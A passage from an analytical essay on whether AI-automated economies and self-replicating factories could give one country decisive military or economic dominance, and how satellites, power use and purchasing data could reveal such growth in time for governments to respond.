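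Binder replies that industrial output is military power. An automated economy could outproduce any rival in shells and drones, and would need few workers to make them and ever fewer soldiers to use them, so a small population would no longer limit a country's strength. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that quantity alone can change the nature of a war, since a thousand times more warheads would make a nuclear war even more destructive.

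But the fastest-growing economy makes machine tools, steel and power stations. Output spent on drones doesn't go into growth, and an economy that spends half its output on weapons takes twice as long to double. Growth also gives no protection against weapons that already exist. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines could threaten the leader's cities however many factories the leader had. The leader might use its output to build a defence, but we can't tell from production figures whether such a defence could work.

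Better technology might get around this. In the Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could mean a technological lead of 30 years, enough for military dominance. The figure matches the time economies have recently taken to double. But past growth came largely from better technology, whereas an automated economy can double by building more of the same factories. Having twice as many of today's drones is not equivalent to having drones from 30 years in the future. Twice the GDP therefore implies a 30-year lead only if the leader's research advances as fast as its output.

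Growth on Earth also ends eventually, and followers could then catch up. Davidson suggests that a leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space first. A country with 90 per cent of world output that took 90 per cent of the solar system's energy would keep its share indefinitely. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take much more than 60 per cent of the energy.

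Growth could therefore be decisive for a large country or bloc that automates years ahead of the rest, keeps its technology to itself and faces no attack. A small seed would also need a doubling time far shorter than any that existing industry supports. There are also doubts about fast growth itself. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to such growth and found most of them unlikely to prevent it, but still concluded that high confidence was unwarranted. A claim that growth would be decisive deserves even less confidence, because it also depends on how governments behave.

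### What observers could see

A rival can respond only to growth that it notices. A seed on Earth with the NASA factory's mass, power and 120-metre disc would need 0.04 square kilometres of solar panels if they delivered 40 watts per square metre. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most of the world's land about every five days with ten-metre pixels, so the panels would fill about 400 pixels from the first day. The infrared cameras on the American Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 metres across. The factory's disc would fill about one of them at the start and 36 after five doublings.

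A self-replicating site is much easier to see than to identify, because people build solar farms and factories all the time. Unlike ordinary sites, it keeps doubling while receiving far less material than it adds. At 96 per cent closure, it produces 25 tonnes of new machinery for every tonne delivered. Observers could detect that ratio after a few doublings by comparing images of the site with the freight it receives.

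The table shows when the system would pass some round-number thresholds and how long it would then take to match the world's current power use.

| Threshold | Doublings completed | Doublings left | Time left if it doubles yearly | Monthly | Every ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 square kilometre of panels | 4.6 | 18.9 | 19 years | 19 months | 6 months |
| 100 MW, a load that a grid operator has to plan for | 5.9 | 17.6 | 18 years | 18 months | 6 months |
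| 1,000 MW, a large power station | 9.2 | 14.3 | 14 years | 14 months | 5 months |
| 1 per cent of the world's energy use | 16.8 | 6.6 | 7 years | 7 months | 2 months |

Purchases could give a warning at about the same stage. If the seed has 20 humanoid robots and buys their gear units, its ninth doubling needs units for 5,120 more robots. The world's gear makers could supply enough for 500,000 or so robots a year, so this is 1 per cent of their yearly capacity. If the doubling took a month, the system would be buying 12 per cent of what they could supply in that time, and they would notice. A system with higher closure would buy less, so observers would depend more on images and power use.

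If a large economy automated first, the build-out would be visible from the beginning. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods and bring idle factories back into use. Machine-tool orders would jump, as they did in 1940. These signs would not reveal the purpose of the build-out, because a commercial boom and an attempt to outgrow the rest of the world would look the same for several years.

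A large secret programme will not necessarily be discovered. The American plants that enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War employed tens of thousands of people. Copper was so scarce that the project borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury for its magnets. The public learned what the plants were for only in August 1945, although Soviet intelligence had informants inside the project. But the United States, Britain and France exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, built in the satellite age, in 2009, more than two years before it began enriching uranium.

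An automated factory would employ fewer people who could report on it than Oak Ridge did. But a self-replicating system covers twice as much land after each doubling, so it becomes easier to detect as it grows, whereas an enrichment plant stops growing once it is built and may go unnoticed year after year.

The time between detection and response can matter more than the sensitivity of the instruments. Suppose governments need six months to identify a site and agree on what to do. In that time, a system that doubles every year completes half a doubling, one that doubles every month completes six, and one that doubles every ten days completes 18. Eighteen doublings would take a 100 MW system past the world's present power use. Detecting the fastest system at 50 MW instead of 100 MW would help little, because it would give governments only ten more days.

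Microscopic replicators that fed on living things would leave even less time. Hal Finney objected that if they copied themselves every 100 seconds, a rise in global temperature would give only minutes of warning. An instrument that detected them at a total mass of one tonne would add only about 22 doublings, or 37 minutes, to the warning.

Finney's objection assumes that the replicators have already spread around the world. If they started in one place, they would use up the nearby biomass and could then grow only as fast as they spread. Freitas assumed that airborne replicators could spread no faster than the average wind speed of ten metres a second, and calculated that they would need about a month to reach the whole globe. Detection near the source could therefore leave days or weeks to protect distant regions, though not the area around the release.
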